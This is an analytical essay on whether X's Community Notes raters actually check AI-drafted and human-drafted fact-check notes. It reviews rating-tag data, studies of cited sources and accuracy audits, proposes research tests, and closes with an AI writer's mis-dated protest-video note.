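Raters attached at least one tag to 88.1% of the ratings in Li and Bakker's sample. The R Street Institute counted tags on a much larger scale, comparing AI notes from 24 accounts, which drew 1.7 million ratings, with all human notes from the same seven months, which drew 31.9 million. The table shows how often raters chose each tag. Percentages for the favourable tags, listed first, are shares of favourable ratings, and the rest are shares of unfavourable ratings. Li and Bakker count Somewhat Helpful ratings in both groups.

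| Tag | AI notes, Li and Bakker | Human notes, Li and Bakker | AI notes, R Street | Human notes, R Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the claim | 69.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 65.4% |
| Clear | 64.9% | 64.9% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% | 59.2% | 53.6% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 47.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% | 50.6% | 42.4% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% | 39.2% |
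| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% | 21.2% | 33.3% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% | 25.3% | 25.5% |
| Irrelevant sources | 15.9% | 15.9% | not given | not given |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% | 31.9% | 31.6% |

Li and Bakker's figures are the fairer comparison because they cover AI and human notes on the same posts. The R Street Institute's human notes include many about cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers rarely write about. About 18% of its human notes also defend the post instead of correcting it, which X does not let AI writers do. Still, the two studies agree on most points. Raters praise the AI notes' sources more often, complain less about their tone, and call them incorrect just as often as human notes.

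Raters ticked "good sources" more often for AI notes, and independent ratings of the cited outlets give that judgment some support. Li and Bakker looked up the cited websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets on their factual record. On a scale from 0 to 5, the outlets in AI notes averaged 3.48 and those in human notes 3.21. A second set of ratings, which combines six expert sources, also ranked the outlets in AI notes higher. The AI program cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of human notes, while human writers linked to X itself in 18.7% of theirs.

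Raters could have judged the sources correctly from the outlets' names alone. Media Bias/Fact Check also grades the outlet, not the article, so a Reuters report about the wrong flood would still count as a good source. The agreement between raters and expert grades shows that raters can tell reputable outlets from poor ones, but not that they compare notes with articles.

"Irrelevant sources" is more informative, because a rater usually has to read the cited page to know that it doesn't bear on the note. The rate for this tag was 15.9% in both groups. If those raters read the pages, the AI notes cited better outlets, but the pages were no more relevant. If most did not, the tag records guesses, which could easily produce equal rates.

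The R Street Institute's data present a similar puzzle: only human notes ever lacked a link, yet raters who rejected notes complained about missing or unreliable sources equally often for human and AI notes. Some raters may have opened the AI notes' links and found them inadequate, which would be real scrutiny. But the rates may also match because human notes on obvious scams can lack a link without drawing complaints.

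The "incorrect" tag comes closest to a judgment about truth. Li and Bakker found no significant difference between the AI and human groups, whose rates were 24.0% and 22.6% in one order or the other, and the R Street Institute's figures are even closer. Similar rates could mean that AI and human notes are about equally accurate, but they could also hide a large difference in accuracy. Suppose 10% of human notes contain an error and raters notice half of those errors, while 25% of AI notes contain an error and raters notice a fifth. Raters would then notice an error in 5% of each group. Smooth writing might well make errors harder to notice. Raters can also tick "incorrect" because they dislike a note's conclusion, and the data don't distinguish them from raters who found a mistake.

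These percentages don't reflect that AI notes drew a smaller share of unfavourable ratings. In the R Street Institute's data, 31.8% of ratings on AI notes were Not Helpful, compared with 35.3% on human notes. As a share of all ratings, "incorrect" therefore comes to about 10.1% for AI notes and 11.2% for human notes, so raters accused AI notes of error slightly less often. The differences in tone are several times larger. "Argumentative or biased" comes to about 6.7% for AI notes and 11.8% for human notes, and "opinion or speculation" to about 9.0% and 13.8%.

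The R Street Institute interprets its results as evidence of quality. It relies on the "verdict success rate", the share of notes that ended as Helpful among those that ended as either Helpful or Not Helpful. The rate was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes. The tags suggest that this large gap comes mostly from raters finding the AI notes calmer and better sourced, and only slightly from finding them more accurate. Calmness still has some value because a note that avoids speculation is often more accurate too, even if language models produce a calm tone easily.

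The most common complaint about AI notes in the R Street Institute's data was "note not needed", which appeared in half of the Not Helpful ratings and has little to do with accuracy. One rejected note correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. A rater can tell that a post is a joke from the post alone, so these ratings show that people read the posts with some care, but not whether anyone checked the facts.

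### Links, outlets and helpful votes

Raters already responded strongly to links before AI writers existed. In *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, Solovev and Pröllochs (2025) studied 41,128 notes and 2.8 million ratings from October 2022 to June 2023. The odds that a rater would find a note helpful were 2.70 times as high if it linked to an outside source. If 60% of raters approved a note without a link, about 80% would approve a similar note with one. Links mattered more than any other feature they examined, including the note's length, its tone and the popularity of the account it corrected.

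Solovev and Pröllochs expected this result, partly because raters may not want to put effort into checking a note's claims. A visible justification would then make them more confident without any checking. They also suggest that people may apply a simple rule, such as "experts are usually correct". Both explanations describe deference. Their third explanation is that a link shows the writer's effort and knowledge. Deference would then be a reasonable habit, since writers who bothered to find a source probably also took more care with the facts.

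AI writers weaken that last connection, because a program can find a link with almost no effort. Li and Bakker's results are consistent with this. Among human notes, those with more links got better ratings. Among AI notes, the number of links made no difference, perhaps because raters had stopped treating links as a sign of effort, or because one link was enough and nearly all the notes had one.

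Approval also varied with the kind of source. Solovev and Pröllochs found that links to professional fact-checkers were associated with the largest increase in the odds of approval, about 41%, followed by links to social media posts at 39%. Links to public authorities and news outlets were associated with smaller increases, while links to scientific literature were associated with odds about 12% lower.

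The result for scientific papers is easier to explain if raters prefer sources they can take in quickly than if they are mainly verifying claims, since a paper is usually stronger evidence than a post. A fact-check puts its verdict in the headline, whereas a paper may take an hour to read and may be behind a paywall. The result may also reflect subject matter, because notes that cite papers tend to deal with disputed subjects such as vaccines, where any note will meet opposition. The study controlled for whether a post was political but not for whether its claim was scientific.

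Kangur, Chakraborty and Sharma (2024), in *Who Checks the Checkers?*, again used Media Bias/Fact Check to grade the sources cited in notes from January 2021 to January 2024. Notes that cited outlets with a poor factual record were less often rated helpful, and fewer raters agreed with them. Kangur and colleagues conclude that raters pay attention to how factual a source is. That may be true, but the grades apply to whole outlets, so the finding fits equally well if raters judge outlets by reputation. The measure of agreement also uses the question that Birdwatch removed, so it describes only early raters.

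The two studies disagree about political bias in sources. Solovev and Pröllochs found that a note linking to a highly biased site was about 7% less likely to win approval than one linking to a site with little bias. Kangur and colleagues found that notes with left-leaning or right-leaning sources were rated helpful more often than notes with centrist ones. Solovev and Pröllochs's estimate is probably the better guide because, unlike Kangur and colleagues, they analysed individual votes and adjusted for features of the note and the post.

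Li and Bakker tested more directly whether raters favor notes that cite well-known sources. They compared notes that cited particular websites, holding constant the number of links and the rater's politics. Notes citing Reuters were rated slightly higher, by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Citing the BBC, CNN, the Guardian, Wikipedia or Snopes made no clear difference. The increases were larger for links to X (0.06) and Facebook (0.09), which are not prestigious sources.

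Li and Bakker explain that such links often lead to the original post or video behind a misleading claim. A rater can open one in seconds and see, for example, that the clip is three years old. This result is therefore the strongest evidence in these records that raters verify notes, but it is only suggestive. Writers choose their sources, and a note can link to the original clip only when someone has found it, so these may be the cases where the answer was obvious. The increase for links to X also appeared only in human notes, and the estimates for most news outlets are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect of name recognition.

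### Tests the rating records would allow

Researchers could use the same records to get closer to measuring whether raters verify notes. The four studies above count links or grade outlets, but none compares each note with the page it cites. Their results can show which sources raters like, but not whether approval falls when the source is missing or doesn't support the note.

The simplest test would use dead links. A researcher would collect new notes each day, record which links failed to load, and see whether those notes received lower ratings and more complaints about sources. Raters who never open links would treat a dead link to Reuters like a live one. No one would have to decide whether any note was true. X's admission test for AI writers tolerates a few broken links, so there should be some to study. The test would show only whether people opened the links, not whether they compared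 what they found with the note.

To test that comparison, a researcher would need notes with working links to pages that don't support them, and it would be best to compare notes that cite the same outlet. The R Street Institute counted 2,431 links to Reuters in AI notes. If one in twenty led to an article that did not support the note (an invented figure), there would be about 120 such cases. At the average of 55 ratings per AI note, they would have drawn more than 6,000 ratings. Comparing these with ratings on well-supported notes that also cite Reuters would measure how well raters tell supported notes from unsupported ones when the outlet's name can't explain the difference. Someone would have to read the articles, and the early deletions would remove some of the worst notes from the sample.

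The time stamps can be used to study errors that come to light later. Suppose a note on Monday calls a flood video old, and on Tuesday an airport authority confirms that the video is real. Monday's ratings would show who found the mistake without help, and Wednesday's would show how people responded once the answer was public. If approval was high on Monday and fell sharply by Wednesday, raters were following the news and not checking for themselves.

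Li and Bakker have run a general version of this analysis, without separating true notes from false ones. Ratings of human notes became slightly less favourable over the first day, by about 0.04, and ratings of AI notes fell by about half as much. This may be because later raters know more, or just because they are different people. Timing would also limit a test that separated true notes from false ones. The R Street Institute found that about three quarters of the notes that reached a status did so within 15 hours, so many corrections would arrive after most raters had moved on.

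Contradictory notes on the same post would provide another test, because anyone who marks both Helpful has approved a false note. Li and Bakker's 21,978 paired ratings would be a good place to start, since a tie is much more informative when the notes contradict each other than when they agree.

Researchers could also measure the time between one person's consecutive ratings. Someone who rates notes on two unrelated posts eight seconds apart probably hasn't read a news article in between, although someone who reads several notes in separate tabs and then rates them all at once would produce the same short gaps. A long gap wouldn't show that the rater checked anything, because they may have just put their phone down.

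None of these tests could show whether the purple AI label makes raters more or less careful. X attaches the label to every AI note, so its records have no unlabelled AI notes for comparison. The R Street Institute concludes that experiments would help in studying how raters respond to AI authorship.

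## Where raters spend effort and what they object to

A volunteer who sees a note on a complicated claim can scroll past it, which leaves no rating in X's records. The worked example assumed that 20 people rate every note and asked how many of them check it. On X, people also choose whether to rate a note, and their choice may depend partly on how much work it looks like.

### Hard claims draw fewer ratings

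Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, tested this idea on posts about vaccines. They collected posts from January 2024 to June 2025 that had a proposed note calling them misleading. X did not admit AI writers until September 2025, so human contributors wrote these notes. The researchers recruited 382 American adults to judge the posts with the notes removed. Each participant saw 15 posts, and each post had two judges. The researchers dropped posts that neither judge thought made a claim about vaccine safety, which left 2,250.

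Their measure of difficulty is a single survey question, in which participants rated how difficult it would be to fact-check the claim, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). Participants gave their impression without having to fact-check the claim.

Of the posts that participants called very easy to check, 9.3% had a note with Helpful status, compared with 5.0% of those they called very difficult. Each step up in difficulty lowered the odds of a Helpful note by about 19%, after adjustment for the post's likes and reposts and the author's followers. Volunteers wrote as many notes on hard claims as on easy ones, but those on hard claims received fewer ratings. The best-rated note on a post averaged 69 ratings, and that number fell by about 6.5 with each step, or roughly 25 from the easiest claims to the hardest.

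Participants also found claims more believable when they were harder to check, rating the hardest 2.8 out of 5 and the easiest 1.7. Only 4.6% of posts that were both hard to check and believable had a Helpful note. Wack and colleagues conclude that volunteers spend their effort on the falsehoods least likely to fool people.

Skipping hard notes is bad for coverage, but it isn't obviously bad for accuracy, because a rater who skips a false note hasn't approved it. The missing ratings were also mostly favourable. Each step up in difficulty reduced a note's Helpful ratings by about 14% of their average number, and its Not Helpful ratings by only about 4%, a drop small enough to be chance. If raters deferred to notes whenever checking looked like hard work, favourable ratings should have held up on the hard claims. This suggests that people who can't easily judge a note tend not to rate it. These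 data are too old to show whether that is also true when an AI has supplied a smooth explanation.

Raters were more likely to tag a note as missing key points when the claim was harder, by about 0.7 percentage points per step in difficulty, against an average of 21.8%. They were no more likely to tick "incorrect" or "missing or unreliable sources". Wack and colleagues infer that notes on hard claims are incomplete rather than wrong. That may be right, but a rater can spot a missing point by comparing the note with the post, while finding an error usually means opening the source or knowing the subject. If few raters do that, complaints about errors would stay flat even if the notes contained more of them. Notes on hard claims probably do contain more errors, since a claim that is hard for raters is hard for writers too.

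I would not lean heavily on the tag result in any case.

X's form has 16 tags. If Wack and colleagues tested each one separately, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about a third of the time.

### Laziness or harder cases

In their study's title, Wack and colleagues blame laziness, but they also tried to rule out other explanations. One was that the hard claims were true, so raters were right to leave them without a note. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 fact-check all 2,250 posts with web search and passed the doubtful cases to GPT-5. The models rated 18.0% of the easy posts, 14.9% of the middling ones and 21.0% of the hard ones as true, so the share did not rise steadily with difficulty.

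But the models were also less confident about the hard posts and took longer over them, averaging 77 seconds against 66. Wack and colleagues treat this as proof that the survey measured something real. It also suggests the evidence on those posts was less clear. A rater who reads the sources for ten minutes, can't decide and closes the page leaves no record, just like one who never started.

Part of the gap in ratings may be an effect of display rather than a cause, because more people see a note once X shows it. Based on totals in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026), notes that X displayed averaged 183 ratings and the rest averaged 69. If vaccine notes behave similarly, the 4.3-point difference in display rates would explain roughly 5 of the 25 missing ratings, leaving most of the drop to another cause.

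Raters may avoid hard cases to protect their scores. They lose points when they disagree with a note's eventual status, so rating a note is risky when its outcome is hard to predict. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that after X introduced this scoring, posts on controversial topics received fewer notes than other posts did. Their result is about writing notes, and controversial claims aren't always hard to judge, but raters could be cautious for the same reason.

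The difficulty scores are unreliable, because two people judging the same post hardly agreed (reliability was 0.075, where 1 would be perfect). Wack and colleagues point out that random disagreement usually makes a relationship look weaker, so the true effect may be larger than they measured. A more serious problem is that participants judged the claim without seeing the note. A good note can make a hard claim easy to check by linking to a page that settles it. Measuring how long it takes to confirm each note from its own sources would come closer to testing effort.

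The fall in ratings is probably real, although only 155 of the posts had a Helpful note. Laziness, uncertainty and raters' wish to protect their scores are all plausible reasons for it.

### What raters write when they can use words

Collaborative notes show raters' objections in more detail, because raters can type suggestions for Grok's next draft. De and colleagues gathered 211,850 ratings and suggestions on 19,146 versions of these notes. Only about 10,600 of them, or one in twenty, were written suggestions. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to sort these by type, and its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators on a test sample. The shares below exclude 143 suggestions that were too garbled to classify.

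| What the rater does | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Challenges a claim in the note | 40.1% |
| Comments on the rules or on whether a note is needed | 21.4% |
| Asks for or adds context | 15.7% |
| Criticises the sources | 7.3% |
| Gives a personal or moral opinion | 6.7% |
| Objects to AI writing notes | 4.8% |
| Edits the wording or layout | 4.1% |

Some of these raters had clearly checked the facts. One complained that none of the cited sources showed the picture in the post. Another wrote that a video was from October 2024, not 2026, and named the person behind the original. So at least some volunteers catch errors that a real link to a reliable outlet can hide.

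However, 48.8% of suggestions contained no name, date, link or other detail that someone else could check. Only about 13% included a link. These raters may still have checked the note carefully, since someone can write "this is wrong" after an hour of reading. Detailed suggestions can also be wrong, and De and colleagues did not test whether the suggestions were correct.

About 5,400 suggestions, or 2.6% of all the feedback, contained a checkable detail. This shows that some checking happens, but there may be much more of it, because a rater who opens the source and finds that the note is sound has nothing to suggest, and one who finds a mistake may just press Not Helpful. The 2.6% therefore can't be compared with the worked example, where roughly 15% of a crowd had to verify a false note before extra raters helped.

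### Better scores after redrafting

As Grok redrafted collaborative notes, their Helpfulness scores rose on average from the first version to the last, and notes with seven or more versions gained the most. De and colleagues attribute the increase to human feedback.

Some of the gain in scores would have occurred whatever Grok changed. X replaces poorly rated versions more readily than well rated ones, and a low early score is often partly bad luck, so the next score tends to be higher. As this would predict, the drafts that started lowest gained most. The raters also changed between versions, as only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version rated the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth.

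De and colleagues compared types of suggestion across 285 redrafts that had adopted at least one, which should help separate real corrections from cosmetic ones. Redrafts that answered a challenge to the note's claim gained about 0.085 on the Helpfulness score, and those that adopted an edit to wording or layout gained about 0.081. Whether the suggestion came with checkable evidence made no reliable difference. Grok adopted 37.7% of criticisms of sources, the highest rate for any type, but these brought no reliable gain.

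The estimates are rough because they come from only 285 cases. Still, if raters were mainly checking notes against evidence, we would expect factual corrections to raise scores more than a tidier layout does. A higher score means that raters preferred the new version, but these results don't establish that it was more accurate.

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes gained Helpful status and were shown to the public, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people. Even if the 1.8% counts every version separately, the rate per post would be only about 3%. The low rate mostly reflects a shortage of ratings rather than harsh judgment by well-informed raters. A note generally needs ten ratings to reach Helpful status, and the median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, against 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones. Collaborative notes may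 also have started on more obscure posts, since 76.5% of the posts had no other proposed note.

### Veterans and partisans

De and colleagues found that people who rate collaborative notes are more experienced than people who rate other notes, having submitted 936 ratings each on average compared with 252. They also split more sharply into two political camps, and 83.3% of them had already earned the right to write notes.

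Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings from 2021 to 2025 and found that, across Community Notes as a whole, 20% of raters had supplied about 80% of them. The most active tenth were also the most polarised, and they rated notes on the same authors' posts far more often than random choice would produce.

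Nudo and colleagues deleted the ratings of the ten most active raters, out of 1.3 million, and reran X's scoring program. Of the 152,565 notes displayed with Helpful status, 4,587 (3%) lost it. Most of those notes were presumably close to the threshold, where a few ratings decide a note's status.

It is unclear whether these raters' large influence is good for accuracy. They are experienced, but the motive that leads partisans to look for flaws in a note also leads them to vote down notes without any. De and colleagues found that suggestions from high-volume raters were associated with slightly larger gains in score and suggestions from strongly partisan raters with slightly smaller ones, but these scores measure approval rather than accuracy.

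There is very little evidence about how other raters check notes. Nineteen in twenty pieces of feedback on collaborative notes are ratings without a written reason, so it is unclear how many of the sources those raters read. What veterans do on an unusual kind of note is also not a reliable guide to the behaviour of the less experienced people who rate most AI notes.

### Posts where only an AI proposed a note

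As noted in the first section, 42% of posts with a Helpful note in June 2026 had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues took this as a sign that contributors were satisfied with the AI note. In their abstract, they are more careful and infer only that people did not feel motivated to propose an alternative.

The absence of a competing note is weak evidence that contributors checked the original. A contributor may also have written nothing because they trusted its Reuters citation, had no time, or never saw the post. Many raters could not have written a competing note because they hadn't earned the ability to write notes. Writing one is also an unusual way to object, since anyone who dislikes a note can quickly mark it Not Helpful.

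The figure also covers only posts where a note reached Helpful status, so it mostly leaves out AI notes that people disliked enough to vote down. Raters approved the notes that remain, and the absence of competing notes adds little evidence beyond that approval.

A single note on a post was normal before AI writers arrived. In Wack and colleagues' vaccine sample, the median post had one proposed note and the average was 1.15. Miller and colleagues also report that 30% of posts with a Helpful note had no AI proposal. They attribute this to the limits of what AI writers can do, rather than to AI writers having judged the human notes adequate. That interpretation is sensible, and a similar explanation could apply to the 42%.

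Between September 2025 and February 2026, AI notes rose from 93 a month to 8,109, while human notes rose from 59,880 to 69,401, according to the R Street Institute. The institute concludes that AI writers were adding notes, not displacing people. The figures are a rough test of whether AI notes satisfied people who would otherwise have written their own, since human output should then have fallen. If the institute is right, many of the posts with only an AI note would have had no human note anyway, so the lack of one doesn't show what human writers thought of the AI's work.

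Those figures stop in March, before the share of notes drafted by AI jumped. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, however, argues that AI contributors are replacing the people who were meant to form the community. Indicator's earlier article *Grok, is this true* cites research by Renault and colleagues, who found that people proposed substantially fewer notes after Grok became available on X. The researchers did not claim that Grok caused the drop, but a user who can ask Grok about a post has less reason to write a note on it. That would be another reason some posts have no human proposals.

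X could settle much of this by holding back AI notes on a random sample of posts for a day. If people wrote notes on few of those posts, the 42% would mostly reflect posts that human writers never reach. If they wrote many, X could compare them with the withheld AI drafts to see how often the two disagreed about the facts. X already randomises in a similar way when it submits a second AI note on a tenth of eligible posts.

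### Notes that lose Helpful status

X keeps scoring a note as new ratings arrive, so a displayed note can later be hidden. According to Nudo and colleagues, X locks a note's status once the note is 14 days old.

Chuai and colleagues studied 437,396 notes and 35 million ratings from late 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of the notes, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost Helpful status. Notes were more likely to lose it if they were on posts about health or politics or on posts by accounts with many followers, and less likely if the posts had pictures or video.

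Chuai and colleagues argue that some notes vanish after being displayed because display attracts partisan raters. Late checking would be a more encouraging explanation, with someone opening the source after the note appears and finding that it doesn't fit, but they think it unlikely. They tracked ratings for four hours before and after each note appeared. The number of ratings jumped by 39% at display, and by 90% for the notes that later vanished. Raters who had usually agreed with the note's author in the past became more favourable on balance, and those who had usually disagreed became less so. Most raters belonged to neither group, and they also became more favourable. If late checking had exposed an error, this middle group should have turned against the note.

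The study measured favour as upvotes minus downvotes in each quarter of an hour, so it can miss a fall in the share of upvotes when more people vote. Suppose a note draws 6 upvotes and 2 downvotes before display, and 12 upvotes and 5 downvotes after it. Net votes rise from 4 to 7, although the share of upvotes falls from 75% to 71%. The middle group could therefore have come to like the notes that vanished less without the measure showing it. Higher turnout could also explain the apparent polarisation, because a larger crowd with unchanged opinions would push supporters' net votes up and opponents' net votes down.

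Chuai and colleagues then reran X's scoring program without the ratings of people who usually disagreed with a note's author. The scores of the vanished notes rose more than those of other notes, so opponents' ratings helped to make them vanish. But the opponents may have been right, since removing the objections to a false note would also raise its score. Better evidence of bias is that opponents turned most clearly against notes citing high-quality outlets and showed no clear change towards notes citing right-leaning ones. Raters who objected to poor sourcing would be expected to do something closer to the reverse.

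Chance, rather than partisan voting or accuracy checking, probably explains some of the disappearances. X displays a note as soon as its score crosses the threshold, and a note with few ratings can cross it by luck and fall back below it when more arrive. The notes that disappeared did have lower scores than the ones that lasted.

On balance, a change in who rates the notes explains more of the pattern than late checking does, at least in the first few hours. Chuai and colleagues did not fact-check the notes, and the period they examined was too short to include errors that take days to surface. A blind fact-check of a few hundred notes that lost their status and a few hundred that kept it would show whether the notes that lost it were false more often.

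Their data end more than a year before the first AI note, so the 30.2% may not apply to AI notes. The Community Writer's proposed notes each get about two fifths as many ratings as other notes. If the notes X displays are also rated less often, fewer raters could overturn them, whether because they found a mistake or because they only dislike the correction.

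## Whether approved notes are accurate

To find out whether notes are true, someone outside the rating system has to check a sample of them against the evidence. A sample of displayed notes shows how far the public can rely on them. Measuring how well raters separate accurate notes from inaccurate ones also requires checking notes they rejected, and ideally some that never got enough ratings for a decision. The auditor should judge each note without knowing its status, because knowing that raters approved it may make the auditor more lenient.

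Auditors also have to decide what counts as accurate. A note can be true even if its link leads to an unrelated page, or it can faithfully report a source that is wrong. Checking the same notes against the facts and against their cited pages can therefore give very different accuracy figures.

### Audits from before AI writers

Defenders of Community Notes most readily cite a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA, led by researchers at the University of California San Diego, in which reviewers judged 97% of 205 randomly sampled notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. The notes came from the year after December 2022, and the reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*.

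With only 205 notes, sampling error alone means the true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 94% to 99%. Vaccines were also a favourable subject, because health agencies had already published a great deal about them and a note writer could usually find a good source. A claim about an explosion an hour ago is harder to check. All the notes date from well before X admitted AI writers, so the study doesn't measure the present system. We also can't tell from a single accuracy rate what raters contributed.

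Miller and colleagues still rely on this study when they describe Community Notes as accurate. When they evaluate their own AI notes, they call a note "low quality" if raters rejected it or its writer deleted it, so a false note that raters liked does not count as low quality.

X has also measured accuracy directly, using professional reviewers. In its *Introduction* to the program, X says that reviewers rated most notes in its pilot test highly on accuracy, and that it was rare to find a note that "reviewers agree is inaccurate". X does not give an error rate or the number of notes or reviewers. Requiring agreement also lowers the number of errors counted. If two reviewers each independently spotted 70% of the false notes, both would flag only about half of them. X does not appear to have published later results from these reviewers, and the pilot took place years before the first AI note.

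### An audit that included rejected notes

Wu and colleagues' study of health notes is more useful here because they audited rejected notes as well as approved ones. They collected English-language health notes up to August 2025, a month before X admitted AI writers. Raters had reached a verdict on 3,713 of them, 2,971 Helpful and 742 Not Helpful. The researchers compared the 634 Not Helpful notes that still had working links with an equal number of Helpful notes.

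Software fetched each cited page, split it into passages of a few hundred words and kept the passage closest in meaning to the post. GPT-4.1 then checked relevance, meaning whether at least one passage helps a reader evaluate the post's claim, and correctness, meaning whether the note distorts any of the passages. Notes that passed both tests went to HealthJudge, a small model that the researchers had trained to predict raters' verdicts.

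| Share of notes that passed | Rated Helpful | Rated Not Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 89.3% | 71.5% |
| Relevance and correctness | 75.2% | 44.3% |
| Both, and HealthJudge's prediction | 73.2% | 5.5% |

About a quarter of the approved notes failed one of the first two tests. Wu and colleagues write that 11.7% of Helpful notes failed the relevance test, though the figures in their table give 10.7%. Another 14.0%, or 89 notes, cited a relevant source but misrepresented it.

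Wu and colleagues contrast these failures with the rejected notes, where they say their method departs from raters' verdicts in only 5.5% of cases. The two sets of figures aren't comparable. The 5.5% is the share of rejected notes that passed all three tests. The largest drop, from 44.3% to 5.5%, comes at the third test, which relies on HealthJudge, a model trained to imitate raters. HealthJudge had probably already seen the raters' verdicts on many of these notes. Wu and colleagues trained it on 542 of the 742 Not Helpful notes and used 634 of the same 742 in the audit, so at least 434 notes must have been in both sets, although they say that no notes overlapped.

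Raters favoured notes that represented their sources faithfully. Among approved notes, 75.2% passed both tests, compared with 44.3% of rejected notes. If the Helpful notes outside the sample resembled those in it, about 89% of the notes that passed both tests got a Helpful verdict, as did about 68% of those that failed. The pass rate was 70% among all notes with a verdict and 75% among approved notes. On these figures, the raters improved accuracy a little but still approved two thirds of the notes that misused their sources.

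GPT-4.1 saw only one passage from each page, so it may have failed good notes that relied on another part of the page. If such errors were equally common in both groups, the estimate understates how well raters distinguished good notes from bad ones.

The Helpful notes also had more links in total (1,330, against 907 for the Not Helpful notes), and a note needed only one relevant passage to pass the relevance test. If every link in both groups had the same 58% chance of being relevant, about 84% of Helpful notes and 71% of Not Helpful notes would pass, close to the observed 89% and 71%. So the relevance test is weak evidence of raters' judgment.

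Helpful notes had more links, which should have made them more likely to fail on correctness, because a single distorted passage was enough to fail. Yet among notes with a relevant source, 84% of the Helpful ones passed, compared with 62% of the Not Helpful ones. This is the best evidence from any of the audits that approval tracks accuracy, but it doesn't show that raters opened the links. Partisan notes that exaggerate their sources often sound partisan, so raters could have rejected them for their tone.

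The audit also leaves out the notes on which raters reached no verdict, which were 87.9% of all health notes.

### How far to trust the judge

The audit's accuracy depends on the judgment of GPT-4.1, which made the decisions. Three graduate students reviewed 100 of its relevance decisions and 100 of its correctness decisions, and their majority view matched the model's on all 100 relevance decisions and 99 of the correctness decisions. But the students saw each decision together with the model's written reasoning and marked whether the reasoning justified the decision, so they did not judge the notes independently.

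The near-perfect agreement could mean that the model was nearly always right, or that the students found its explanations convincing and looked no further. They were in much the same position as a rater reading a tidy AI note, so their agreement can't rule out the problem under study. A proper test would have had them label the 200 cases before seeing the model's answers.

### Three kinds of error, and the claim about fluency

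Two human experts then read the 89 approved notes that had a relevant source but failed on correctness, and agreed on a cause for each. In some, the cited source did not support the claim. In others, the writer had misread the source or reported it selectively. In the rest, the writer had drawn a broader conclusion than the evidence allowed.

A note on cancer is an example of the second kind, though Wu and colleagues don't say whether raters approved it. The post claimed that COVID vaccines had caused a spike in cancer. The note replied that cancer rates had fallen since the pandemic began, and cited a study of medical records. But the study had found fewer cancer diagnoses, as happens when patients can't get to a clinic. A rater would have needed to read the abstract fairly carefully to notice the difference between diagnoses and cancer rates.

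Wu and colleagues conclude from these errors that raters often reward fluent writing over accuracy, but they did not measure how fluent the notes were. To support the conclusion, they would need to show that the faulty notes raters approved were better written than the faulty notes raters rejected. Without that comparison, the errors show that raters often approved notes that misused their sources, but not why.

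A rater could also reasonably approve a note despite its poor link. One approved note answered a post claiming that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. The note failed the relevance test because it linked to a general page from the association about heart disease risk, which did not mention vaccines. But the post's claim is absurd, and a rater may have known how hard it is to find a page proving that an organisation never said something.

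This may also explain how 97% of vaccine notes could be accurate while a quarter of approved health notes failed a test of their sources. If most of the failing notes were true, raters were getting the facts right and tolerating loose citations. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different samples and different judges. If it is true, it is a concern for future notes, because raters who rely on what they already know can't do so when a subject is new to them.

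### No audit of displayed AI notes

No published audit appears to have checked whether AI-drafted notes with Helpful status are true. Both Miller et al. and the R Street Institute measure quality by how raters judged the notes.

The closest evidence comes from a second part of Wu and colleagues' study, in which 15 AI models wrote notes for the same 1,268 posts. In one version, each model searched the web itself, using as many sources as the human writer had and nothing published after the human note. GPT-4.1 applied the same two tests as before. Where raters had approved the human note, 94.2% of the notes by OpenAI's o3 passed both tests, compared with 75.2% of the human notes. Where raters had rejected the human note, 89.9% of o3's notes passed, compared with 44.3% of the human notes.

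Part of this advantage comes from the study's design. The models wrote their notes from the same short passages that GPT-4.1 later used to check them, while the human writers could have read the whole page. A human note based on the page's last paragraph might fail only because the passages left that paragraph out. Model quality also mattered a great deal. Notes from Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, passed only 53.3% and 51.7% of the time on the two groups of posts, so AI-written notes are not always faithful to their sources.

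Three people also compared 100 pairs of human and AI notes without knowing which was which, and preferred o3's note in 87 of them. They made one overall choice per pair based on accuracy, neutrality, relevance and other qualities, so the result doesn't show whether they preferred o3's notes for their accuracy or their writing. X's raters never saw any of these notes.

Health is also a subject on which AI writers can find good sources. DiResta found election rumours much harder. State and local government sites often block automated visits, so her program may be unable to read an official's explanation that any person could open, and it then has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker publishes the same information. Some rumours also turn out to be true, and someone who knows about the events has to look into them first. A good audit would therefore sample breaking news separately from settled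 subjects.

An audit would be manageable. In June 2026, about 3,600 of the Community Writer's notes reached Helpful status. If about 95% of them were accurate, a random sample of 400 would estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. Auditors would need similar samples of rejected and undecided notes, and X would have to supply the text of the notes its program deleted. Even if the earlier accuracy rate of 97% still held, this one program would have put more than 100 inaccurate notes on display in four weeks.

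### The false note about a protest video

The best-documented error by an AI note writer is the draft that wrongly dated MSNBC's October 2025 video of a Boston protest to 2017. Zesty Walnut Grackle, an AI writer that was one of the program's top contributors at the time, proposed the draft. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, and the BBC both confirmed that the video came from that month's "No Kings" protest.

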